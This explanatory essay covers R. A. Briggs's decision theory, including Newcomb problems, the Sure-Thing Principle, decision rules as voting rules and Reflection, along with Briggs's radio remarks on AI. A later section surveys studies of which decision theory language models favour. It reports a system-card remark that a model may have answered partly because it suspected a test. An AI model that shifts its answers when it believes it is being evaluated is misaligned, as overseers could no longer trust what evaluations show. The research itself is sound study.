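# R. A. Briggs on Decision Theory, and Its Bearing on AI Ethics

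## Briggs's career, statements about AI, and the basic concepts

R. A. Briggs is a philosopher at the University of Chicago. They work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what its choices will bring about, and on the related question of how confident an agent should be in its beliefs. They also write about metaphysics and gender. Some of their papers appeared under the name Rachael Briggs, and radio listeners know them as Ray. Briggs has written very little about AI itself. The main reason someone interested in AI might read their work is that a correct theory of rational choice would hold for a person, a committee or a machine.

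Briggs received a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009 under Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher known for his work on conditionals and possible worlds. The thesis, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, was about degrees of belief. Briggs then held research posts in Australia at Sydney, Griffith and the Australian National University, and was briefly an associate professor at Queensland after that. Briggs was a professor at Stanford from 2015 to 2024 and has been at Chicago since.

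Briggs's August 2024 publication list contains one book, *What Even Is Gender?* (2023, with B. R. George), and about two dozen articles, on chance, time, truth, conditionals, group agents, belief and choice. None of the articles is on AI ethics. The closest items in the same document are a talk at a 2017 conference on decision theory and AI, and a Stanford undergraduate course, "Computers, Ethics, and Society", which Briggs taught with the computer scientist Keith Winstein in spring 2020. A course title is weak evidence of anything more than an interest. Briggs doesn't seem to have turned to AI since moving to Chicago. In spring 2026 the University of Chicago listed four recent courses under Briggs's name, on personal identity, transfeminism, Bayesian epistemology and non-classical logic, and its selection of Briggs's publications included nothing on AI.

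That leaves the radio.

### What Briggs has said on air

Since 2019, Briggs has co-hosted *Philosophy Talk*, a weekly American public radio programme, with Josh Landy, who directs Stanford's philosophy and literature initiative. Several episodes deal with AI, and they are the best source for Briggs's views on it. They are easy to misinterpret, because the hosts open each one by arguing two sides of the question before the guest comes on.

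Taken at face value, the openings of Philosophy Talk episodes suggest that Briggs completely reversed their position in three years. In *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022), Briggs took the robots' side, arguing that machines were getting smarter all the time, that scientists might someday build one with real emotions, and that we could hold it responsible like anybody else if it misbehaved. When Landy objected that a conscious robot might suffer, Briggs replied that this sounded like a reason not to have children. Briggs was still on the same side two years later, in *Can A.I. Help Us Understand Babies?* (2024). Briggs said that children first memorize their times tables and later come to understand multiplication, and asked why a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a huge number of examples) couldn't do the same.

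In Philosophy Talk's *Alan Turing and the Limits of Computation* (2025), the hosts swapped sides. This time Briggs said that computers can't think and that nobody can have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend, since it would never understand them. Briggs was criticizing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If I trick you into thinking that my coffee cup is solid gold, Briggs said, you should conclude only that I have fooled you, not that the cup is gold. Landy replied that we have no better evidence than conversation for the minds of other people. Both arguments are decent, but we can't tell from them what either host believes.

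The programme's blog makes this clearer. A post published two days before the 2022 episode, Philosophy Talk's *Digital Persons?*, argues against making robots that are persons, on the grounds that today's machines only imitate us, a robot with feelings could suffer terribly, and nothing should be both a person and a product. Landy makes the same points in the broadcast, some of them almost word for word, but Philosophy Talk's website lists the post among Briggs's contributions. So Briggs, it seems, wrote the case against robot persons in the same week that they argued for robot persons on air. The companion piece to the 2024 episode, Philosophy Talk's *Welcome Our New Language-Learning Robot Overlords*, names no author and combines the two hosts' parts into a single back-and-forth. These pieces are scripts for a debate, so the 2022 post is no better a guide to Briggs's own views than the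 broadcast.

Briggs's remarks to guests are better evidence, but only a few are assertions. Many are questions of the kind a good interviewer asks without endorsing the answers.

One concerns legal personhood. The guest in 2022, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, described a proposal once before the European Parliament to make sufficiently complex robots legal persons. Bryson thought this would reward bad engineering, because a company that built a machine it could neither understand nor predict would shift its liability, and some of its taxes, onto a thing that doesn't care what happens to it. Briggs agreed, saying that actual people are responsible when such a robot malfunctions and "you don't want them to get off the hook". But Briggs said this was a good reason not to give legal personhood to a robot *that isn't a moral person*. The argument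 doesn't address a robot that is one, if there could be such a thing. Bryson went further and denied that robots and personhood have any connection.

Briggs then suggested that we might think of a device as an extension of its owner. A phone lets its owner search for more information and reach more people, so perhaps it is less like a companion than an extra capacity. Bryson liked this idea, and said that a well-designed system should express the moral decisions of whoever owns and operates it. Briggs replied that some of their own devices serve the manufacturer's values, in ways they don't approve of. Social media rewards engagement even when that means neglecting the rest of one's life. Designers assume that users are white, middle-class and able-bodied, and not everyone is. Briggs left open what follows from this, and asked Bryson on Philosophy Talk whether such a device corrupts its owner's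 values or has other values imposed on it, and whose extension it really is. Bryson answered by discussing European transparency rules, which would help owners find out how a device works but don't settle whose extension it is.

Briggs is more relaxed in the third assertion. People form one-sided attachments to podcasters and minor internet celebrities, and they pretend to have social relationships with dolls. Briggs found most of this harmless, so long as everyone knows that it involves some suspension of disbelief. Bryson picked up on that condition, because her complaint was about companies that trick people into giving a machine their time. On this view, the problem with a companion robot would be any deceit involved, not the affection.

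Briggs also asked, without taking a position, why we are willing to speak of Google as an agent that learns and wants things but won't speak of robots that way. Bryson answered that a corporation consists of people whom the law can deter, and that an AI with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company".

Briggs made their clearest first-person statement about AI, on its use for homework, in a 2024 conversation with the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank. They described the chatbot as a tool that follows instructions only roughly and may keep people from doing their own work, and called this "closer to my view" than the comparison some people make to a graphing calculator. They gave the example of a student who asks for a summary of the reading and can't trust what comes back. The objection about reliability applied to the chatbots of early 2024 and weakens as they improve, but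 the objection about not doing the job yourself gets stronger, because a student with a perfect summary has even less reason to read the book.

In the same episode, Briggs worried about illustrators who were losing work to image generators. They asked Frank whether this was one more round of industrialization, or whether drawing is an act of communication and something is lost when nobody is communicating. At the end of the programme, Briggs tentatively sided with the worry. Replacing human creative labour seemed to them different from using AI to find new drugs or design mathematical graphs, "but I'm not quite sure how". In 2025 Briggs raised a similar thought, mostly as a question, with Juliet Floyd, a Boston University philosopher who studies Turing. Mathematicians already use computers to help with proofs but still have to understand the results, and Briggs asked whether society could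 use AI in the same way, as a tool that doesn't replace people. This concern is a steadier theme in Briggs's remarks on Philosophy Talk than anything about machine minds.

The last relevant episode is Philosophy Talk's *The Examined Year* (December 2025), with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Briggs introduced the subject by citing the harm that chatbots were doing, including incidents in which they had advised self-harm. Narayanan argued that faked images are an old problem, and Briggs agreed, recalling the photographs of girls with fairies that fooled some of the British public around 1920. Briggs suggested that maybe people who know that fairies don't exist and that photographs can be faked are a little harder to fool, then asked how listeners might spot false claims about AI. Narayanan proposed starting to teach children about it in elementary school. Podfriend's *Philosophy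 Talk* page, which lists episodes to the end of May 2026, has no new title about AI from that year, only a repeat of a retrospective on the philosopher Daniel Dennett that touches on AI.

These few opinions are sensible, and many other people share most of them. None of them draws on decision theory. But the remark about the fairies is a good introduction to the technical work, because it is about how evidence should change belief, which one can express in numbers.

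### Credences and how they change

Philosophers who study belief formally assign an agent *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is certainty that something is true, and a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain is as confident that it will rain as that it won't.

Suppose a viewer has credence 0.2 that the mayor takes bribes, and then sees a clip that appears to show him taking one. She thinks there is a 50% chance that such a clip would surface if he takes bribes, and a 1% chance that somebody would fake one if he doesn't. How confident should she now be that he takes bribes?

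It helps to imagine 1,000 mayors about whom the viewer knows just as much. Of these, 200 take bribes, and 100 of the 200 appear in clips. The other 800 are honest, and forgers make clips of 8 of them. So 108 mayors appear in clips, 100 of them are guilty, and the viewer's new credence should be 100/108, or about 0.93. If forgery becomes so easy that an honest mayor has a 1 in 5 chance of being faked, forgers make clips of 160 honest mayors, and the viewer's new credence should be 100/260, or about 0.38. The same clip is now weaker evidence of guilt because an honest mayor is much more likely to appear in one.

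The rule behind this sum is *conditionalization*: on learning E, the new credence in A should equal the old credence in A given E. In symbols,

new P(A) = old P(A given E) = old P(A and E) / old P(E).

The old credence in A given E is how confident the agent was in A on the supposition that E is true. When an agent who conditionalizes learns E and nothing else, they adopt that conditional credence as their new credence in A.

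The arithmetic also shows that, of the two kinds of knowledge Briggs mentions, knowledge about fairies does more to protect a viewer from being fooled by the fairy photograph. If her credence that fairies exist is one in a million, and forgery is as rare as it was for the first mayor, she should still put the chance of fairies at only about 1 in 20,000 after seeing the photograph. She hardly needs to know about forgery. A faked clip of a politician taking a bribe is harder to dismiss because politicians do take bribes, so the viewer has to rely on what she knows about fakes.

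One famous argument that credences should obey the rules of probability uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. Assume that they will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if they win and that they think has a 0.6 chance of winning. If a bookmaker sells them one bet on rain and another on no rain for 60 cents each, they pay $1.20 and collect exactly one dollar whether or not it rains, so they lose 20 cents. If their two credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could have guaranteed a profit by buying the bets from them instead.

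Defenders say that the guaranteed loss dramatizes a fault already present in the agent's opinions, whether or not the agent ever meets a bookmaker or is willing to gamble. Owning both bets amounts to owning a dollar, yet the agent values that dollar at $1.20 when it is split into two bets and at a dollar when it is whole. Critics answer that the argument assumes too much about how credences relate to betting, for instance that someone who will take each of two bets separately must be willing to take both together. In other Dutch books, the bookmaker sells some bets today and others after the agent has learned something. Philosophers have used these to argue for conditionalization. It is much less obvious that they expose a fault in the same way, and Briggs has said a good deal about this.

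### Expected utility

Credences alone don't determine what an agent should do. The agent also needs *utilities*, numbers that represent how much it values each outcome. Utility is not money, and it doesn't have to be selfish. A person who cares only about the welfare of cats assigns higher utilities to outcomes with happier cats.

The standard theory combines the two. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

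EU(A) = P_A(o₁) × U(o₁) + P_A(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of act A, U(o₁) is the utility of the first outcome, and P_A(o₁) is its probability if the agent does A. According to the theory, the agent should choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

Suppose a traveller can leave for the station early or late, and has credence 0.3 that the roads will be jammed. If she leaves early, she catches the train either way after a dull wait, and she gives that outcome a utility of 6. If she leaves late, she gets 10 when the roads are clear and 0 when they are jammed and she misses the train. Leaving early has an expected utility of 6, and leaving late has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should leave late. If her credence in a jam were above 0.4, she should leave early. She should also leave early if she had a wedding to get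 to and missing the train had a utility of −20, because leaving late would then have an expected utility of only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

The meaning of "if the agent does A" is seriously disputed. It could refer to how likely the outcome is given the news that she does A, or to how likely A is to cause the outcome. These likelihoods are the same for the traveller, but they differ in some choices, and rival decision theories conflict in those cases.

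Briggs wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on expected utility theory, which first appeared in 2014 and which they updated in 2023. The entry presents two kinds of argument for maximizing expected utility.

The first argument concerns the long run. The traveller might face the same choice on 1,000 mornings, with an independent 0.3 chance of a jam each time. If she always leaves late, then by the law of large numbers her average utility will almost certainly fall between 6.5 and 7.5, above the 6 she would get by leaving early. Over many trials, the act with the higher expected utility will very probably do better.

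This argument has obvious weaknesses as a case for a general theory of choice. People choose a career or a spouse once or twice, not 1,000 times. The trials may not be independent, since a bridge closure can jam the roads every morning for a month. And the law of large numbers implies only that a bad long run is very improbable. A conclusion about what she *should* do also requires the premise that she should be guided by what is very probable, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish.

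The other kind of argument starts from preferences and uses a representation theorem. It assumes some conditions that a rational agent's preferences ought to meet. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefer one or be indifferent between them. With a few more conditions, one can prove that there is a set of probabilities and a set of utilities such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem like this in the 1940s for gambles whose probabilities are given. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved one that derives the probabilities from the preferences as well. These theorems fix the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales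 differ.

This is a lovely result because it derives averaging from conditions that never mention averages. But the philosophical argument also needs the premises that rational preferences meet those conditions and that an agent who can be *represented* as having certain credences and utilities really has them. The second premise is shakier than it looks, because the same preferences also fit other descriptions, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent combines them with values by some rule other than averaging. Someone who claims that the credences are really in the agent's head, and not just a convenient way to describe the agent's preferences, must explain why the usual description is the true one.

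The encyclopedia entry describes two kinds of objection to the rule itself. One is that nobody can follow it, and the other is that a rational agent sometimes shouldn't. No human being can list every possible outcome of every available act, assign each a probability and a utility, and add up the products. The usual reply is that expected utility is a standard for judging choices, not a procedure for making them. Similarly, one can judge a chess move by whether it leads to a forced win, even though no player could work that out at the board. I see nothing wrong with that reply as far as it goes, but every agent has limited time, and the reply gives such agents no guidance on how to choose.

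Critics who argue that the rule is sometimes irrational object either to its conditions on preference or to its results in extreme cases. Completeness is an easy condition to dispute. Someone choosing between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. A slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the person were indifferent.

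Infinite values cause another problem. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is worth 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit. The first possibility adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected utility, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and each later one also adds 1, so the total is infinite. An agent who maximizes expected utility should therefore give up any finite amount of utility to play a game that yields 4 units or less three times out of four. A theorist can avoid this result by limiting how good an outcome can be, but must then say where the limit is and why.

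The most popular objection concerns risk. Its proponents reject the Sure-Thing Principle, the principle that a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. Savage's theorem relies on this principle, but many thoughtful people violate it and continue to do so after someone explains the violation to them.

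## What a rule for choosing has to give up

### The Sure-Thing Principle

The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, one option pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1 million on tickets 12 to 100. Many people take the certain million. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million.

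The Sure-Thing Principle rules out this pattern of choices. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whatever the person picks, so only tickets 1 to 11 should matter, and on those tickets the two choices are identical. No assignment of utilities makes the pattern fit expected utility theory either. If $0 has a utility of 0, the certain million has the higher expected utility only if 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and in that case the 11% chance of $1 million also has a higher expected utility than the 10% chance of $5 million.

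In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak argues that people who choose this way can be rational. In her theory, an agent has credences, utilities and a risk function, r, which sets how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. To score a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome, then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement to the score.

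Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The first gamble offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Each step up adds 1 to the utility, and the cautious agent squares the probability of reaching it, so she scores the gamble at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
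| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |

She takes the certain million and then the shot at $5 million, just as many people do.

In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Briggs argues that such an agent gets into trouble when her choices are spread over time, and that she loses a way to simplify her decisions. The Allais gambles can illustrate both problems. Suppose she will first learn whether her ticket is between 12 and 100, which would win her $1 million. If it isn't, she may choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, she wants to take the million. But once she learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11, the million scores 1 and the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will gamble. If she foresees this, she will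 pay a small fee beforehand to have the gamble removed. She then gets $1 million minus the fee whatever her ticket is, when she could have had the full million by turning the gamble down.

Most of us simplify decisions this way without noticing. A person deciding whether to insure her bicycle ignores all the ways her life might go in which the insurance makes no difference. The Sure-Thing Principle permits this. The cautious agent can't safely do it, because what she wants on tickets 1 to 11 depends on what she would get on tickets 12 to 100, and her other decisions also involve many possibilities in which her choice makes no difference.

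Buchak holds that Briggs's arguments fail. A defender of her theory could say that the agent should make a plan and stick to it, though the agent would then have to turn down a gamble that she prefers when the time comes. On simplification, the defender can reply, as supporters of expected utility do, that a standard for judging choices doesn't have to be easy to apply. That seems fair to me. Losing a shortcut is a real drawback, but it is weaker evidence of irrationality than paying a fee for nothing.

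### Decision rules as voting rules

Buchak and Briggs disagree about how to combine probabilities with utilities. There is an older dispute about which probabilities to use, and Briggs took it up in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010). The paper compares evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory (BT). Let K range over the possible states of the world that the agent's choice can't affect, and let U(A, K) be the utility of doing A in state K. Then the three rules score an act like this, adding over all the states:

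EDT(A) = Σ P(K given A) × U(A, K)

CDT(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

BT(A) = Σ P(K given A) × [U(A, K) − b(K)]

Here b(K) is the benchmark for state K, which we can take to be the average utility of the available acts in that state. EDT ranks an act higher if it is good news. CDT ignores the news and uses the agent's present credences about the state. In benchmark theory, the agent uses the news to estimate which state she is in, but judges the act only by comparing it with the alternatives in that state.

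The famous test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. The contents of both boxes are now fixed. Should she take one box or two?

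Briggs's idea is to treat a decision rule as a way of counting votes. The voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act, and each has the credences that the agent would have after choosing that act. The one-boxing self is 99% sure that the million is there, and the two-boxing self is 99% sure that it isn't. If utility is just dollars, they value the acts as follows:

| Voter | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
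|---|---|---|
| One-boxing self | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Two-boxing self | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Under EDT, each self reports only the value of its own act, so one-boxing wins by 990,000 to 11,000. Under CDT, each self values every act, and the agent averages these values, weighting each self by her credence that she will perform its act. Two-boxing wins by 1,000 whatever the weights. Under benchmark theory, each self reports how far the value of its own act is above or below the average value it assigns to all the acts. The one-boxing self reports −500 and the two-boxing self +500, so two-boxing wins again.

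Both voters prefer two boxes, but EDT recommends one. This is an awkward result for EDT, though one-boxers famously reply that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers don't. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward people who are going to choose badly, and that by the time anyone chooses, their choice can't affect whether they get the reward.

CDT has trouble when the selves disagree. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live with psychopaths than die. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He will be 90% sure that he is a psychopath if he presses, and 1% sure if he doesn't. The self that presses then values pressing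 at −89 and wishes it hadn't pressed, while the self that doesn't press values pressing at 8.9 and wishes it had.

If Paul starts out 5% confident that he will press, CDT gives pressing a score of about 4, so under CDT he should press. This is terrible advice, because as soon as he takes it, he will expect to die. Under EDT and benchmark theory, he should not press. A defender of CDT can point out that Paul should become more confident that he will press as he leans towards pressing, and that once his confidence passes about 9%, he should not press under CDT either. But then he leans away from pressing, his confidence falls, and pressing looks good again.

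Briggs argues that EDT and CDT also get some cases right that benchmark theory gets wrong. Such a case is easy to construct. A red box holds $5 and a blue box holds $6, whatever anyone predicts. A black box contains an $89 fine if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would choose red, and otherwise contains $1. She should clearly take the $6. But if she picks red, the average of the three boxes is −$26, so red beats this benchmark by $31. If she picks blue, the average is $4, so blue beats it by only $2. Benchmark theory therefore tells her to take the $5 because of the fine in the black box, even though she would not open that box in either case. One could exclude silly options from the average, but that requires a rule for which options are silly.

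Briggs thinks it is no accident that all three rules have counterexamples. Voting theorists have shown that no voting rule can do everything we want, and Briggs sets two conditions that an adequate decision rule should meet and proves that no rule meets both. A simpler puzzle gives the flavour of the result, though not the proof. Imagine three doors and a perfect predictor:

| If the agent will pick | Behind A | Behind B | Behind C |
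|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| B | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $3 | $2 |

One rule that seems fair lets the A-self and the B-self settle how A compares with B when they agree, and treats the other pairs the same way. This rule ranks the doors in a circle, because the A-self and the B-self both rank A above B, the B-self and the C-self both rank B above C, and the C-self and the A-self both rank C above A.

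### Two objections and the tickle defence

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, discussed the paper in a thread called *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*. One commenter, who hadn't read the paper, suggested that more information might solve the problem. Many voting paradoxes arise because ballots record only the order of a voter's preferences, and they disappear if voters can also say how strong those preferences are. In decision theory, utilities provide that information. Another commenter replied that Briggs's conditions mention only the order, so they apply to every rule that produces an order, including rules that use utilities.

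The reply is correct. In the door puzzle, we know every prize to the dollar and the circle is still there. But a better version of the objection is that strengths of preference give us a reason to reject one of the conditions. If one voter slightly prefers tea and another will die without coffee, we shouldn't care much about rules that ignore the difference.

A critic in the thread also objected to the paper's motto, which Briggs borrowed from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey: "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." The motto seems to justify taking methamphetamine, since the person you become will strongly want it. The defender replied that Briggs is considering choices that change what the agent believes, not what she wants, and the critic conceded the point.

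Briggs also thinks that the selves usually agree, because of the *tickle defence*. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a craving to smoke and cancer. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. But the gene leads to smoking through the craving, which the agent can feel before she chooses. Once she has taken account of this "tickle", her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. All her future selves then have the same credences and agree on the value of each act. EDT's score for each act matches CDT's, and benchmark theory subtracts the same amount from every act's score, so all three rules choose the same act.

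The defence requires an agent who knows her own beliefs and inclinations. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has noticed something about her that she can't detect, her choice is still evidence of what was predicted. Some philosophers have used mathematical models of deliberation, in which an agent's beliefs and inclinations adjust to each other step by step, to argue that introspection won't remove this connection between choice and prediction. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that on an adequate account of rational deliberation, some deliberative processes do remove it. Huttegger calls the proposal modest, which seems right, because showing that deliberation *can* remove the disagreement between the two theories doesn't show that it will.

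### How often the rules disagree

Briggs addressed the practical question in a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, at the 2017 conference Decision Theory and the Future of AI in Cambridge. In the abstract, Briggs argues that cases in which the rules disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem description instead of deciding which rule is correct.

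The smoker's case shows how a description can matter, since the puzzle disappears once we add that she can feel the craving. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives another example. A student lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the possible states and finds that not studying is better in both. Choosing states that don't depend on whether she studies fixes the problem without a new theory of rationality.

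*Newcomblike problems are the norm* claims that most of the problems humans face in real life resemble Newcomb's problem. The writer Nicky Case gives the example of a child who will let a parent into their room only after predicting that the parent won't read the child's diary. People aren't very accurate predictors, but they don't need to be. With prizes of $1 million and $1,000, EDT recommends taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

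Neal (2026) similarly argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Newcomb problems are feasible without anything fantastic if the predictions only have to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in these cases, as CDT recommends, so one can reject Briggs's view that the cases are rare and still be a two-boxer.

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) cites Briggs's talk to support the claim that the differences between decision theories probably don't matter in most situations, then argues that AI may expose those differences more often. Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma against a replica are easy to set up for an agent whose source code can be copied, and successful software normally exists in many copies. Hardly anyone had to bargain with a copy of themselves in 2017, so this doesn't contradict what Briggs said about real life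 then.

### What language models choose

In June 2025, jacktlab asked nine language models whether they would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and all nine chose one (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*). In the survey figures that jacktlab quotes, 73% of decision theorists favour two boxes and 20% favour one, so the models weren't just repeating the majority view of the experts.

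An equally informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, got the same answer from seven newer models. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek calculated that with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so even EDT recommends taking both. Grok got the same result from the same calculation but still chose one box, and it is hard to think of a decision theory that would support that choice.

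*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions on what the various theories imply and 130 on which answer the model itself favours. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 questions right, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98%. So the best models understand the dispute well enough for us to ask which side they take.

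Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models with a better understanding of decision theory agree more with EDT, and that giving a model more computation to think with increases both its understanding and its agreement. But the models may not be following EDT. Mythos 5 often brings up functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would be best. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10 of them.

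One of those 12 cases involves blackmail. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal, which costs her $150 million, and she won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Mythos 5 refused, and both of Briggs's voters, the self who pays and the self who refuses, would have backed it. The paying self is sure that there is no scandal and wishes it had kept the money, and the refusing self knows that paying wouldn't have helped. FDT also recommends refusing, but in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking one box even though both voters prefer two. Twelve transcripts aren't many, and Anthropic notes that the model may have answered as it did partly because it suspected a test.

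A model's answers to philosophy questions may not predict how it plays a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

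This is roughly how a follower of EDT would behave, because a similar player's choice is easier to predict from one's own. The models' written reasoning also fits EDT, since it appeals far more to the model's own payoff than to the good of both players. But GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less and less as similarity rose further, until it stopped cooperating, which no standard theory recommends. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, which an agent following EDT well would not do.

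Training can also change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers collected 16 attempts at each game, scored each attempt by how well its choice did on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating against the same opponent, so the training favours defection until every copy defects and they all get nothing.

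The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. It became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The number of times it called cooperation with a twin irrational rose from 0 in 20 tries to 18. The researchers designed the games to make this effect easy to find, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect that ordinary training with several agents could push in the same direction, perhaps much more weakly, but they have no good estimate of how much.

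## How an agent should plan for changes in its own beliefs

The future selves who vote in Briggs's paper on decision rules all deserve to be considered, because each differs from the present agent only in knowing what she chose. But real future selves may be drunk, forgetful or badly taught. Briggs had already asked in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) how far an agent should trust such selves. That paper starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984.

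### Reflection and its counterexamples

Van Fraassen called the principle Reflection:

P₀(A given P₁(A) = r) = r

Here P₀ is the agent's credence now, P₁ is her credence at some later time, and r is a number from 0 to 1. Her credence in rain, supposing that she will later have a credence of 0.7 in it, should be 0.7. Her present credence should therefore be the average of the credences she might later have, each weighted by its probability. If she thinks this evening's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident of rain, she should be 60% confident now.

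Reflection is sensible if the later self will simply know more. But the philosopher David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, if you are certain that you are about to take LSQ, you should already be 99% confident that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, which you have for dinner 10% of the time, and you know that you will later forget tonight's meal. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, so under Reflection it should be 0.1 now, even though the plate is in front of you.

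Van Fraassen nevertheless had a Dutch book argument for the principle. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has slipped her LSQ, and her credence that she can fly is 0.01 either way. A bookmaker gives her 1 cent for a ticket that pays him a dollar if she can fly, but the sale is cancelled unless her credence rises to 0.99. He also lets her bet 49 cents at even odds that her credence will rise. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for 99 cents. She considers each bet fair when he offers it.

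| | Her credence rises | It doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | −98 cents | 0 |
| Even bet | +49 cents | −49 cents |
| Total | −49 cents | −49 cents |

If an agent has credence d that her later credence in A will be r, and her credence in A on that supposition is n, a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit of d times the gap between r and n. This Dutch book argument for Reflection is troubling because the one for conditionalization works in exactly the same way, with "she learns E" in place of "her credence becomes r". If the argument for Reflection is bad, perhaps the argument for conditionalization is bad too.

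### How far to trust a future self

Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who have no reason to doubt their future selves. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several propositions, of which exactly one is true. Under Qualified Reflection, she should obey Reflection about A provided that, for every proposition B that she might learn:

(i) P₀[P₁(A given B) = P₀(A given B)] = 1

(ii) P₀[B given P₁(B) = 1] = 1

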